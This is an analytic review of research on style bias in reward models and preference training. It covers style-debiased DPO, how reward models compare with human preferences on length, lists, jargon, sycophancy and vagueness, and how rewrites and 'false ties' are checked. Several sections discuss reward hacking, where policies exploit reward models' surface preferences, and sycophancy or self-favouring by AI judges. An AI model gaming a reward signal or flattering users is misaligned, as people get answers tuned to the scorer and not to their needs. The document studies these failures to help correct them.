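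Many of those rejected answers are correct. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about two thirds agreed with the reference answer on the facts and differed only in style. On AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for, the share was 85%. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of all these answers, which also makes the model less likely to state the facts it has just learned.

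Style-Debiased DPO therefore has another language model score how far the two answers agree on the facts. Where the rejected answer is wrong, training proceeds as usual. Where it is right, the label is reversed and the loss gets the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong.

The paper illustrates the weight w on reversed style-only pairs with an example of five pairs, two with a factual difference and three that differ only in style. Each pair pushes the model one unit toward the style of the reference answers, and the two factual pairs also push it one unit toward the right facts. Ordinary DPO therefore moves the model two units toward the facts and five toward the style. Reversing the three style-only pairs at full weight would make the style push 2 − 3 = −1, which is a new bias against the reference style. With w = 2/3, the style push is 2 −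 3 × 2/3 = 0, and the model still moves two units toward the facts. On AToKE the weight is 0.17, and without it the reversed pairs would outweigh the others almost six to one.

Reversing labels differs from tie training in how it affects the bias in the other pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara note that random labels favor neither style on average, so they only shrink that bias, as in the arithmetic with 100 ties. Reversed labels with the right weight directly oppose it.

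The cancellation has two conditions. The difference in style must be the same in both groups of pairs, which is plausible here because all the reference answers follow one template. It also holds only at the start of training, when every lead is zero and all pairs push equally hard. Let f be the lead that the right answers gain from their facts and s the lead that reference answers gain from their style. The weighted loss is then proportional to

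−log σ(f + s) − log σ(−s)

which for a given f is lowest at s = −f/2. Once the facts give a lead of two points, the loss favors a style penalty of one point. The factual pairs are nearly satisfied by then and have stopped pushing, while the reversed pairs have not. Ties in place of the reversed pairs would not overshoot in this way. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit the problem by keeping training short and the learning rate low.

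In early runs, reversal also made the model repeat itself without stopping, because every reference answer ended the same way and the reversed pairs lowered the probability of that ending. Leaving the end-of-text marker out of the loss fixed this. Reversed labels penalize everything the reference answers share, including features that nobody thinks of as style.

On AToKE, accuracy was 88.5% before the preference stage, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after Style-Debiased DPO. The three ranked in the same order with two other base models. This is good evidence that labeling correct answers as losers reduces accuracy, though each result comes from a single training run.

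The evidence for reversing the style-only pairs instead of dropping them is weaker. On QuALITY, the best result was 59.2% with reversal and 55.8% without the pairs, but the two runs used different learning rates. At the learning rate used for the run without the pairs, reversal reached 56.6%, which is 0.8 points higher. The best results from three random seeds had a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe randomly labeling the style-only pairs as a natural comparison, but they did not run it.

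## Which stylistic attributes should be varied?

Whether a styled version should tie, lose or even win depends on the attribute. One way to find out is to ask people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for five attributes. They then trained reward models against all five, including two that the models hadn't been overrating.

### Five features and two measures

The features to vary are length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. All are common in language models' writing, and a reward model could plausibly learn to favor each of them. Vague claims, for example, are hard to prove wrong, so annotators may rarely penalize them.

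Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers, and generated 22 similar ones. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. The test compares the two rewrites.

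Let Δsᵢ be the score of the amplified version in pair i minus the score of the other version. The skew is the share of the N pairs in which the reward model prefers the amplified version:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human judges preferred the amplified version and 0 if they did not. Then

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

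which is the share of pairs where the reward model and the human majority disagree.

A reward model can have the correct skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Skew shows whether the model favors a feature too much overall, while miscalibration also depends on whether it favors the feature in the same pairs as people do. For example, people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the length pairs. A reward model that picked the longer version in a random 33.7% of those pairs would disagree with people on about 45% of them (2 × 0.337 × 0.663).

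### What people preferred

For every feature except vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited 300 English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three people judged each pair, choosing one answer or "Tie" and explaining why. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. The vagueness baseline is therefore the least independent, since the paper treats a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear flaw.

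They then scored the pairs with four open reward models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and had all learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority picked the amplified version:

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
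| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% |

People chose the structured versions as often as the reward models did, but chose the versions with more jargon less than half as often. This comparison indicates that the reward models are biased toward jargon but not structure. Their choices alone would suggest that structure was the worst bias and jargon was not a bias at all.

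The human rates also differ from those in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs where only one response had the feature, annotators had picked the structured response 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4%. With the content held roughly fixed, the rate for structure rose to about 90% and the rate for jargon fell to 20.9%. In ordinary data, jargon probably tends to come with expertise, which people want, and the rewrites separate the two. The questions and judges also differed, which may explain part of the shift. Still, the imbalance in a dataset seems to be a poor guide to what people think of a feature by itself.

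The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. It was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for vagueness and jargon. A rule that always picked the version with less jargon would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of the jargon pairs.

Zero miscalibration isn't a realistic target, because the judges disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, which gives an average agreement of 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon, 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three judges choosing at random between the two responses would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%, or a little less if some of them chose "Tie". For length and sycophancy, the majority vote on a single pair is therefore close to noise, although the overall rate across 100 pairs is still informative.

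The same test gave a different result for sycophancy when three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as judges. They picked the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. So whether an attribute needs correcting depends on the model, and a developer who gets preference labels from such judges has more reason to worry about sycophancy.

### Does the training data explain the gap?

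For the rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two versions, such as the difference in token count, with which version was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. On average, then, the reward models tended to choose the version with more of a feature, while people slightly favored the one with less. This difference in direction matters more than the difference in size. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, which is accurate only for the sizes of the correlations.

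The jargon figures don't quite fit the paper's suggestion that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Annotators had favored jargon in 54.4% of the relevant training pairs, and the reward models picked it in 47.5% of the test pairs, so they didn't amplify the imbalance. They hadn't learned that people dislike jargon when nothing else comes with it, and the training data gave them little chance to. Retraining a reward model on balanced data would show how much the imbalance matters, but the paper doesn't do this.

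### Training against all five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues started from the finished reward models and ran a separate round of training for each feature. They used the pairs described earlier, in which an original chosen response is preferred to a rejected response with the feature added. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, where the feature appeared at its usual rate.

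Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. The results for the individual features, in percentage points, are much less even:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
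| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for the entire improvement in miscalibration. Across the other three features it rose by an average of 1.7 points.

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had been picking structured answers about as often as people did, and the training pushed them below that rate. They had already been picking the flattering version less often than people did, and the training widened the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. Every new pair has the feature in the rejected response, so the training can push the models past the human rate.

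Both increases could be due to chance, since their intervals include zero. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the scores before and after training as independent samples although they come from the same pairs. The argument for overcorrection therefore depends as much on how the pairs work as on the measured increases.

Vagueness and jargon, the two successes, are also the least purely stylistic features. As the earlier examples showed, adding either one also changes the content, so these pairs partly resemble content-degrading pairs, where the styled version should be rejected.

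Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, jargon skew from 47.5% to just over 23%, and vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively. RewardBench accuracy also fell, by about 0.9 points on average. They chose these three features because training had worked for them on the same test pairs, so the results may be slightly optimistic. But comparing the reward models with people would have led to the same choice before any training, because the models favored only these three features more than people did.

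A developer can therefore measure people's preference for an attribute first and correct only the excess. With 100 pairs, the human rate is uncertain by up to about 10 points in either direction. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the 27 points for jargon, but not one of five points.

### When style is part of quality

Using people's choices as the standard assumes that their taste in style should count. Srivastava and colleagues assume the opposite. In the causal model behind Crome, the true reward depends only on the prompt and on qualities such as factuality and relevance, while length and formatting are only correlated with it. They argue that if different people wrote and labeled the answers, accurate answers would still be better, but the link between bullet points and approval might disappear.

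The reward model should also ignore style because the language model is optimized against it. A language model can easily turn almost any answer into a list. If the reward model gives lists a fixed bonus because they help on average, the language model will learn to write every answer as a list, including those that are harder to read that way.

For Bharadwaj and colleagues, an ideal reward model would have zero miscalibration and a skew close to people's. By that standard, a reward model that penalizes lists that readers find useful is wrong about what makes a good answer.

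The two views conflict most clearly over sycophancy. People picked the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models picked it less often. If human preference is the standard, the reward models penalized flattery too much, and a developer would have to train them to choose it more often. Yet the same paper warns that sycophantic answers can reinforce a user's biases and fail to give objective information. Anyone who accepts that warning could count the extra aversion to flattery after training as an improvement. People's choices in this test are also weak evidence about flattery in practice, because the judges read replies to someone else's opinion.

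The view that style should not count is hard to apply consistently. Srivastava and colleagues name formatting, fluency and length as commonly spurious attributes, but Crome's oracle includes similar attributes among the qualities it lists for some prompts. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, the oracle gave format and conciseness together a quarter of the total weight. It also listed fluency for a translation into Polish and conciseness for a short factual question about a network protocol. The paper's instructions for an AI judge tell it to disregard such features "unless these directly impact the clarity or usefulness" of the content.

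In practice, both groups let style count when it serves the answer. To determine when it does, Crome uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for each prompt, while Bharadwaj and colleagues rely on what people choose.

The easiest case is a prompt that specifies a format. If the user asks for a table, an answer without one has failed to follow the instruction. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a natural-language description of the plumbing in a two-story house, where a bare list of fixtures is the worse answer. A tie label would be wrong in both cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues already use GPT-4o to flag questions that call for a list, but they select pairs using only the responses. They could easily drop the flagged questions as well.

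Other prompts don't mention a format, but one suits them better. Instructions for getting candle wax out of a tablecloth are easier to follow as numbered steps, because the reader looks away to do each step and then has to find their place again. An explanation of why the Moon always shows the same side works less well as a list, because its sentences depend on each other. If people's preferences vary with the prompt in this way, the reward model should learn that variation, and giving every list the same label would make that harder.

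Hedging can look like style but often carries information. Astronomers are confident that Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin, so "may have slowed" adds false doubt. They are less sure how the Moon formed, so an answer that says it "probably" formed from the debris of a giant collision is accurate, and deleting "probably" overstates what they know. If a developer made the hedged version lose, the reward model would learn to favor overconfidence, and labeling the pair a tie would teach it to ignore the difference. Hedging is better handled with content-degrading pairs, in which an answer with the right amount of doubt beats copies with too little or too much.

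### Crome's test with surface attributes

In the control experiment mentioned earlier, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's qualities with five surface attributes, including emoji and fluency, which lowered Crome's accuracy on RewardBench. This appears to show that varying style is a poor use of training data.

The interpretation of this result depends on how the pairs were labeled, and they report only that they made the augmentations using these attributes. If the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the "upgraded" version was labeled as better in each pair, so an answer with improved emoji or formatting would have been preferred to its original. Such pairs teach a reward model to favor surface features, the opposite of what style-only pairs are for, so it would not be surprising if they lowered accuracy. If the pairs were labeled as ties, the result would instead suggest that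 teaching the model to ignore five surface attributes helps less than teaching it about content.

The first reading seems more likely, since the experiment was meant to test the choice of attributes and Crome uses preference labels for its attribute rewrites. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether style-only ties are useful. Fluency is also an odd attribute to call spurious, because an answer that is hard to read is usually worse.

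The surface-trained model is less accurate than Crome, but it may still be more accurate than the ordinary reward model. The experiment's chart gives an average difference of 4.6 points. Crome leads the ordinary model by about 7 points, so 4.6 is probably either the surface-trained model's gain over the ordinary model or its shortfall against Crome. In either case, the surface-trained model would be 2 to 5 points more accurate than the ordinary one. A more direct test would keep Crome's content pairs and add style-only ties for the same five attributes.

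### What a short list leaves out

A reward model can rely on attributes that nobody thought to vary. Training pairs that vary only length and the use of lists provide no direct evidence about emoji, confident phrasing or a closing offer of further help. If the model rewards any of these, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning will make them more common.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward one attribute can strengthen its bias toward another. Suppose the chosen response in the original data typically has one more unit each of quality, length and bold text than the rejected response. A reward model gives these differences weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the chosen response leads by 2.5 points. Adding pairs that push the weight on length to zero reduces the lead to 1.5. Training on the original pairs then pushes the lead back up by raising the weights on quality and bold text equally,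 because the chosen response has one more unit of each. If the lead recovers fully, the weight on quality rises to 1.5 and the weight on bold text doubles to 1.

This can happen when the new pairs are part of a larger training set, as in RRM and Crome. The risk is lower in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who took reward models that had already been trained and trained them further, mainly on the new pairs. However, they report results for each separately trained model only on the feature it was trained against, so it is unclear whether its other preferences changed.

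Research on text classifiers raised the problem earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Nitish Joshi and He He, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, for the finding that counterfactual data can be ineffective when the edits lack diversity. (Joshi is also one of Bharadwaj's coauthors.) Bharadwaj and colleagues respond that this applies to generic edits, whereas theirs target specific biases. That is a fair defense if the goal is to correct those biases, but it doesn't help with attributes outside the list, and targeting a few features makes the edits even less diverse.

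### Finding attributes from the reward model's behavior

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, looks for attributes in the reward model's own choices. A language model called the explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o, then proposes many attributes for each pair of responses. The researchers test each attribute by adding and removing it, as described earlier.

The results of these tests become training data for the explainer. For each pair of responses, the features that changed the score as predicted in both directions form the chosen answer, and an equal number that did not form the rejected answer. DPO then trains the explainer to propose features of the first kind. The table shows how often a proposed feature passed both tests, for three reward models:

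| Source of the proposed features | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4o's examples | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after DPO | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

The first row is Contrastive Explanations, an earlier method whose developers chose its attributes in advance. Its features passed both tests about half as often as those from the fully trained explainer. This supports the objection to short lists, although the methods differ in other ways. For FsfairX-LLaMA3, DPO also raised the explainer's accuracy at predicting the reward model's preferences from 73.6% to 91.6%.

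The explainer still depends partly on predefined lists. To cover more kinds of reward hacking, He and colleagues included Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs in its initial training data, which gave it examples of the five features discussed above.

To make the corrective pairs, He and colleagues add the features that seem superficial to rejected responses from the Skywork data. They report that training on these pairs made the reward models more robust on reward-hacking benchmarks while largely preserving their general ability to judge answers.

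The method automates the search for attributes but still needs a judgment about which ones are superficial, and it builds the pairs without asking people whether they like the feature. Applied to the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, it could easily propose list formatting, which strongly affected those models' scores and may look unrelated to substance. It would then add lists to rejected answers and label the edited answers as losers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, even though people liked the lists as much as the reward models did.

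## How can one check that a rewrite kept the content?

The two responses in a style-only pair should differ only in style, but rewriters often change the content too. If rewriting a response as a list drops a fact, labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to give that fact no value.

### What each label requires

A tie under the original prompt is true only if a reader who doesn't care about the style has no reason to prefer either version. The two versions therefore have to match in four ways:

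- They make the same claims, including the conditions attached to them.
- They give the same answer or recommendation.
- They express the same degree of confidence.
- They follow the same instructions. If the user asked for two sentences, a list of six bullet points isn't equivalent to a two-sentence answer, even with identical facts.

A strict reading of this standard would rule out most changes in length, since only padding lengthens a text without adding content. A more workable version would allow differences that wouldn't matter to the person who asked. Reviewers could still disagree about which differences those are. Leaving "about 27 days" out of the Moon answer removes a claim but keeps the explanation, so some reviewers would accept the tie and others wouldn't.

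Other labels depend less on the rewrite keeping the content. If the label says that the chosen answer is better than a restyled rejected answer, losing a fact from the rejected answer only makes the label more likely to be correct. Ties under unrelated prompts, which both RRM and the final version of Crome use, need no content check, but the prompt must be unrelated to the responses. RRM borrows responses at random, and in a large dataset some of them may come from a near-duplicate of the question.

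### Three rewrites that break the tie

Suppose the plain Moon answer has a third sentence: "The Moon also seems to rock slightly, so over time we see about 59% of its surface." A rewriter could damage it in these ways:

| Instruction | Rewritten passage | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Make it shorter | The Moon turns once in about 27 days because Earth's gravity slowed its spin. | It no longer mentions that an orbit takes the same time, which is the explanation |
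| Make it longer | Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched, as happens to every moon in the Solar System. | It adds a false claim, since Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles irregularly |
| Make it warmer | What a lovely question! The Moon keeps exactly the same face toward us, always! | It replaces the caveat about rocking with "exactly" |

Shortening can also drop a condition. "Cover the rest with brown paper and run a warm iron over it" might become "Iron the rest", which could ruin the tablecloth.

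Changes in confidence are harder to notice. He and colleagues illustrate six suspect features with rewrites of one sentence, "You can expect around 70% accuracy." To make it more assertive, they change "can" to "should", which hardly affects the meaning. To make it look better calibrated, they add "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to the estimate. The prompt includes a variation of about two percentage points between runs but no such confidence level, so the second rewrite adds an unsupported claim.

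### Automatic checks

Comparing final answers works for mathematics, and running tests works for code. Both checks are easy and objective, but they cover only the result. A rewritten solution can lose a step of the argument and still reach the right number. reWordBench includes a transformation that renames variables and strips whitespace from Python code without changing what it does. The transformed code would pass every test, but a programmer would have good reason to prefer the original.

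**Entailment** means that a reader who accepts one text must also accept another. Checking whether the original entails the rewrite finds added claims, and checking whether the rewrite entails the original finds lost ones, so both checks are needed. The shortened Moon answer passes the first check because the original supports everything in it, but fails the second because it doesn't imply that the orbit takes 27 days.

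Entailment classifiers make mistakes. They can associate words like "not" with contradiction, as the experiment with crowd-edited sentence pairs suggested. A classifier may also accept an added claim because it is true, even though the original doesn't support it. And checking entailment doesn't test whether the rewrite still follows the user's instructions about format.

**Listing and matching claims** makes the comparison more detailed. A language model splits the original Moon answer into separate claims (the Moon turns once per orbit, this takes about 27 days, Earth's gravity slowed the spin, and so on) and looks for each one in the rewrite, then checks the rewrite's claims against the original in the same way. This shows which claim is missing, so someone can repair the rewrite instead of discarding it. But splitting can lose what connects the claims, such as a "because" or the order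 of the steps. If the model leaves out "probably" when listing claims from both versions, it can't detect a change in confidence.

**Embedding similarity** turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. It is fast and can detect a rewrite that has changed the subject. It is poor at detecting small but important changes, because a long answer with one condition removed still has nearly the same words and topic. Wu and colleagues' similarity cutoff of 0.7 for texts altered by word deletion or round-trip translation therefore protects against garbled text more than it tests whether the content is the same.

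**A word-by-word comparison** shows exactly which words changed, but it doesn't show whether the meaning did. It is most useful for local edits, where a reviewer can concentrate on the changed words. It suits the rewriting procedure of He and colleagues, in which a language model first quotes the passages related to the target feature and the rewriter then edits around those passages. The comparison is no help after a free paraphrase, because nearly every word may be different.

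### Language models as judges

A language model can check all four criteria at once, including whether each version follows the user's instructions. But it may miss the same things the rewriter missed, especially if the same model does both jobs.

In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues prompt the verifier for a verdict of "Pass" or "Fail" but don't require it to list the differences, so it can pass a rewrite without checking carefully for unintended changes.

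In the global-warming example, the padded copy of the chosen answer adds an explanation that trees absorb sunlight, and that when they are gone the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming." This contradicts the sentence just before it, which says that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The verifier passed this rewrite as changing only conciseness.

The label in that case is still right, because the padded answer is supposed to be worse. But a rewriter also adds padding when it makes a style-only pair for length, and the same mistake there would have produced a false tie.

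Gemini 2.0 Flash's 69% accuracy on Chat Hard, where the worse answer often looks good, is a rough guide to how often such judges err. Spotting a missing condition may be easier, since the judge can compare the rewrite with the original, or harder, since the difference can be a single word.

Yamamoto and Kawahara address another limitation, that comparing two answers can't settle the truth of a detail found in only one of them. For questions about a single fact, such as a date, their judge compares the model's answer with the reference answer. For questions about motives or causes, it checks the model's answer against the source document. The resulting score is

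factual agreement = judge's score × min(1, v_model / v_reference)

where v is the share of an answer's words that lie in runs of three or more words copied from the document. The second factor lowers the score of generic answers that never touch the document's content.

It can also penalize a good paraphrase. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for accuracy, but only 20% of its words lie in copied runs, compared with 40% for the reference answer. The score is then 0.9 × (20%/40%) = 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method treats an accurate answer as wrong because too few of its words are copied. That factor would be a bad choice for checking a style rewrite, where new wording is often the purpose.

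In their method, accepting a false answer is a more serious mistake for the judge than rejecting a correct one, because the method reverses the label when the judge finds a rejected answer correct. Training then makes the false answer more likely. The method reduces the effect of doubtful cases by weighting each pair by the confidence of the judge's score.

### Human review

Human reviewers can notice a missing caveat or misleading emphasis that an automatic check overlooks, but they are slow and also miss things. A reviewer who doesn't know that Hyperion tumbles might accept the claim about every moon as harmless elaboration. It helps to have reviewers mark what was added, removed or changed in strength before they decide whether the versions are equivalent. Asking which version they prefer would instead measure their taste in style.

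Human judgments cost far more than rewrites, so people can check only a sample. If a reviewer finds no damage in 100 randomly chosen rewrites, as many as 3% of all the rewrites could still be damaged (at the usual 95% confidence level).

One could also test an automatic check on a sample of rewrites that reviewers have approved, by deleting a claim or a caveat from half of them and counting how many of the damaged rewrites the check catches and how many of the intact ones it rejects. The catch rate will probably overstate how well the check works on real rewrites, since deliberate deletions tend to be easier to find than accidental omissions.

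### What the main projects did

Srivastava and colleagues include verification prompts for Crome's improved and damaged answers, but none for the paraphrases or for the answers that combine one response's content with another's style. Those last two are used in pairs labeled as ties, and the label is correct only if both answers have the same content. The paraphrase prompt tells the rewriter to keep the meaning "completely the same", but it doesn't check the result. The paper also mentions other checks, such as automated fluency scoring, but an answer can be fluent even if the rewrite dropped a fact.

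Roughly one in eight new pairs survived both verification and the disagreement filter, but that figure doesn't show how many rewrites failed verification alone. A high failure rate would suggest that the verifier also missed more damaged rewrites, since even a good verifier misses some.

An error rate measured for one rewriter can't simply be applied to another. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, rebuilt reWordBench on the advice of its developers because the original data weren't public. They used GPT-4o for the paraphrases and translations, where the original had used Llama 3 70B and a dedicated translation program, and they used newer speech models to convert text to speech and back. A more accurate speech recognizer should garble fewer words, so the same transformation may damage content more often in one version than in the other.

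He and colleagues did evaluate the quality of their rewrites. They sampled 50 response pairs, had GPT-5-mini add or remove a feature, and asked two language models to score each result from 1 (a failed or substantially altered rewrite) to 10 (a minimal edit that makes the intended change). They compared their procedure with a plain request for the same edit and with an edit made without knowing the target feature:

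| Rewriting method | Adding, judged by GPT-5-mini | Removing, judged by GPT-5-mini | Adding, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, judged by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit without a target | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |
| Plain request | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Quoting the relevant passages first | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Quoting the relevant passages first helps most with removal. The procedure also discards features that don't clearly distinguish the two responses, so some of the gain may come from easier edits.

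These scores are weaker evidence that the rewrites kept the content. GPT-5-mini scored its own rewrites, although the second judge gave similar scores. The low scores for untargeted edits mainly show that the judges detect when the requested feature is missing, and an untargeted edit can get a low score without losing any content. Rare failures are also hard to see in an average. If 90% of rewrites scored 10 and the other 10% scored 3, the average would be 9.3.

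One of the paper's representative examples has this kind of side effect. The prompt is "Why are waves always on land?", and the rewriter has to add an invitation to specify the type of wave. It replaces an irrelevant question in the original answer, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with the invitation. The reward model's score rises from −4.16 to −1.69, but the invitation may not account for all of the increase, since deleting an irrelevant question also improves the answer.

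The evaluation also doesn't cover the pairs He and colleagues used to correct the reward models. GPT-4o wrote those pairs and, according to the paper's statement on AI use, also validated them. The consequences are limited because the rewritten answer only has to be worse than the chosen one. Using the same model to write and validate pairs would be riskier with tie labels.

### From damaged rewrites to false ties

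The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 style-only pairs and damages the content in 100 of them. A check catches 80 of the damaged pairs and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones:

| | Damaged | Good | Total | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejected | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Kept | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

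The check reduces the share of false ties from 10% to 2.3%, but the result depends heavily on the rewriter. If the rewriter damaged 300 pairs instead of 100, the same check would miss 60 of them and keep 665 good pairs, so 8.3% of the ties would be false.

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes the first one missed. The 20 false ties that passed the first check probably contain the subtlest damage, such as a softened condition, so a second language model given the same prompt may well miss most of them too. If the second check did catch 80% of them, 4 would remain.

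### Why the usual filter makes it worse

RRM and Crome keep the pairs whose labels conflict with an ordinary reward model's predictions. This filter tends to concentrate false ties, pairs labeled as ties even though one version is better, because a competent reward model's predictions will often conflict with those labels.

Suppose the filter keeps 90% of the false ties and 30% of the true ones. Then 18 of the 20 false ties and about 257 of the 855 true ties remain, so the share of false ties rises from 2.3% to about 6.6%. In general, the filter multiplies the ratio of false to true ties by the ratio of the two keep rates, which here is 90% / 30%, or three.

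How strong the effect is depends on the ordinary model. In the toy model, let the restyled version have one more unit of style than the original and, in a false tie, one unit less quality:

| Ordinary model | Probability it gives the restyled version in a true tie | Probability in a false tie | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards quality (a = 2, b = 0.5) | 62% | 18% | Only the false tie |
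| Mostly rewards style (a = 0.5, b = 1.5) | 82% | 73% | Both |

The filter works as intended for the second model, which has a strong bias to correct, but for the first model it discards the good data and keeps the mistakes. The better the ordinary model is, the more reason there is to doubt the ties it disagrees with.

A simple precaution is to check content again after filtering. In the example, reviewers would read 275 pairs instead of 875, and those 275 are the ones most likely to be wrong. A random sample taken before the filter would give an estimated false-tie rate of 2.3%, when the rate in the training data is nearly three times as high.

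### What a reward model learns from a false tie

If a warm rewrite loses a caveat, it has one more unit of style and one less of quality than the original, so its reward is higher by b − a, where a is the model's weight on quality and b its weight on style. The tie label is satisfied when a = b, which means warmth counts exactly as much as the caveat. If the model ignores style and values quality (a = 2, b = 0), training on this pair lowers a and raises b, the opposite of what the pair was meant to do.

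True ties for the same style push b back toward zero. If the rest of the data keep a at 2, b settles at about 0.04 when 2.3% of the ties are false, 0.10 when 6.6% are, and 0.55 when 30% are. In this simple model, a few false ties therefore bias the reward for style only slightly, but a rewriter that routinely changes the content can bias it considerably.

The direction in which the weights move depends on how the rewriter changes the content. When a longer version also adds a useful fact, its reward is higher by a + b, and training on a tie lowers both weights. The reward model then gives less credit for the fact and may start to penalize length. The same happens when the rewriter shortens an answer and drops a fact, since the longer version is again the better one.

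If warm rewrites regularly drop caveats but are labeled as ties with the originals, a reward model may learn to ignore missing caveats while still penalizing false statements. Its overall accuracy might hardly change, because few benchmark questions depend on a caveat. To find the problem, one would have to compare its scores for answers that differ only in the caveat.

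## What does the rewriter leave behind in the text?

A language model asked to make an answer warmer will usually also correct its spelling, smooth its sentences and add phrases the model tends to use. These unrequested changes are called **rewriter leakage**, and they can occur even when the rewrite keeps every fact. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore measures warmth and polish together, and a reward model trained on the pair can learn from either difference.

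In one of several examples from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote a chatbot reply to make its sentiment positive. The original apologized for not understanding and asked what "task rabbit" meant, while the rewrite began with "Certainly!" and explained what Task Rabbit is. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the original 0.077 and the rewrite 0.108. GPT-4o then made the rewrite negative again, but the result still began with "Certainly!", still explained Task Rabbit, and scored 0.094. Reversing the sentiment removed less than half of the gain, and the rest presumably came from answering the question.

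### How recognizable a model's style is

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It was right for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Much of the difference is in word choice, since shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the classifier's accuracy. Matching length and layout didn't hide the source either. For four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they had to use plain text.

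Those figures are for answers that a model wrote from scratch, while a rewritten answer mixes the styles of its original author and its rewriter. Sun and colleagues could still identify the source more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the text, so the original style largely survives. But *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reported that paraphrasing changed style much more than content and moved it toward the paraphrasing model's own style, so that classifiers attributed the text to the paraphraser. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), rewriting by language models made classifiers more likely to guess that a text's author was older and had stronger moral concerns.

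Leakage would be a bigger problem if models also favored their own style, because a reward model closely related to the rewriter might then score rewrites too high from the start. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that language models acting as judges tend to favor their own responses, but that the usual measure, the judge's score for its own responses minus its score for others', also counts real differences in quality. It proposes comparing the judge's scores with a separate estimate of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) similarly counts a judge as biased only if it favors its own inferior answer more often than it favors a similarly inferior answer from an equally capable model.

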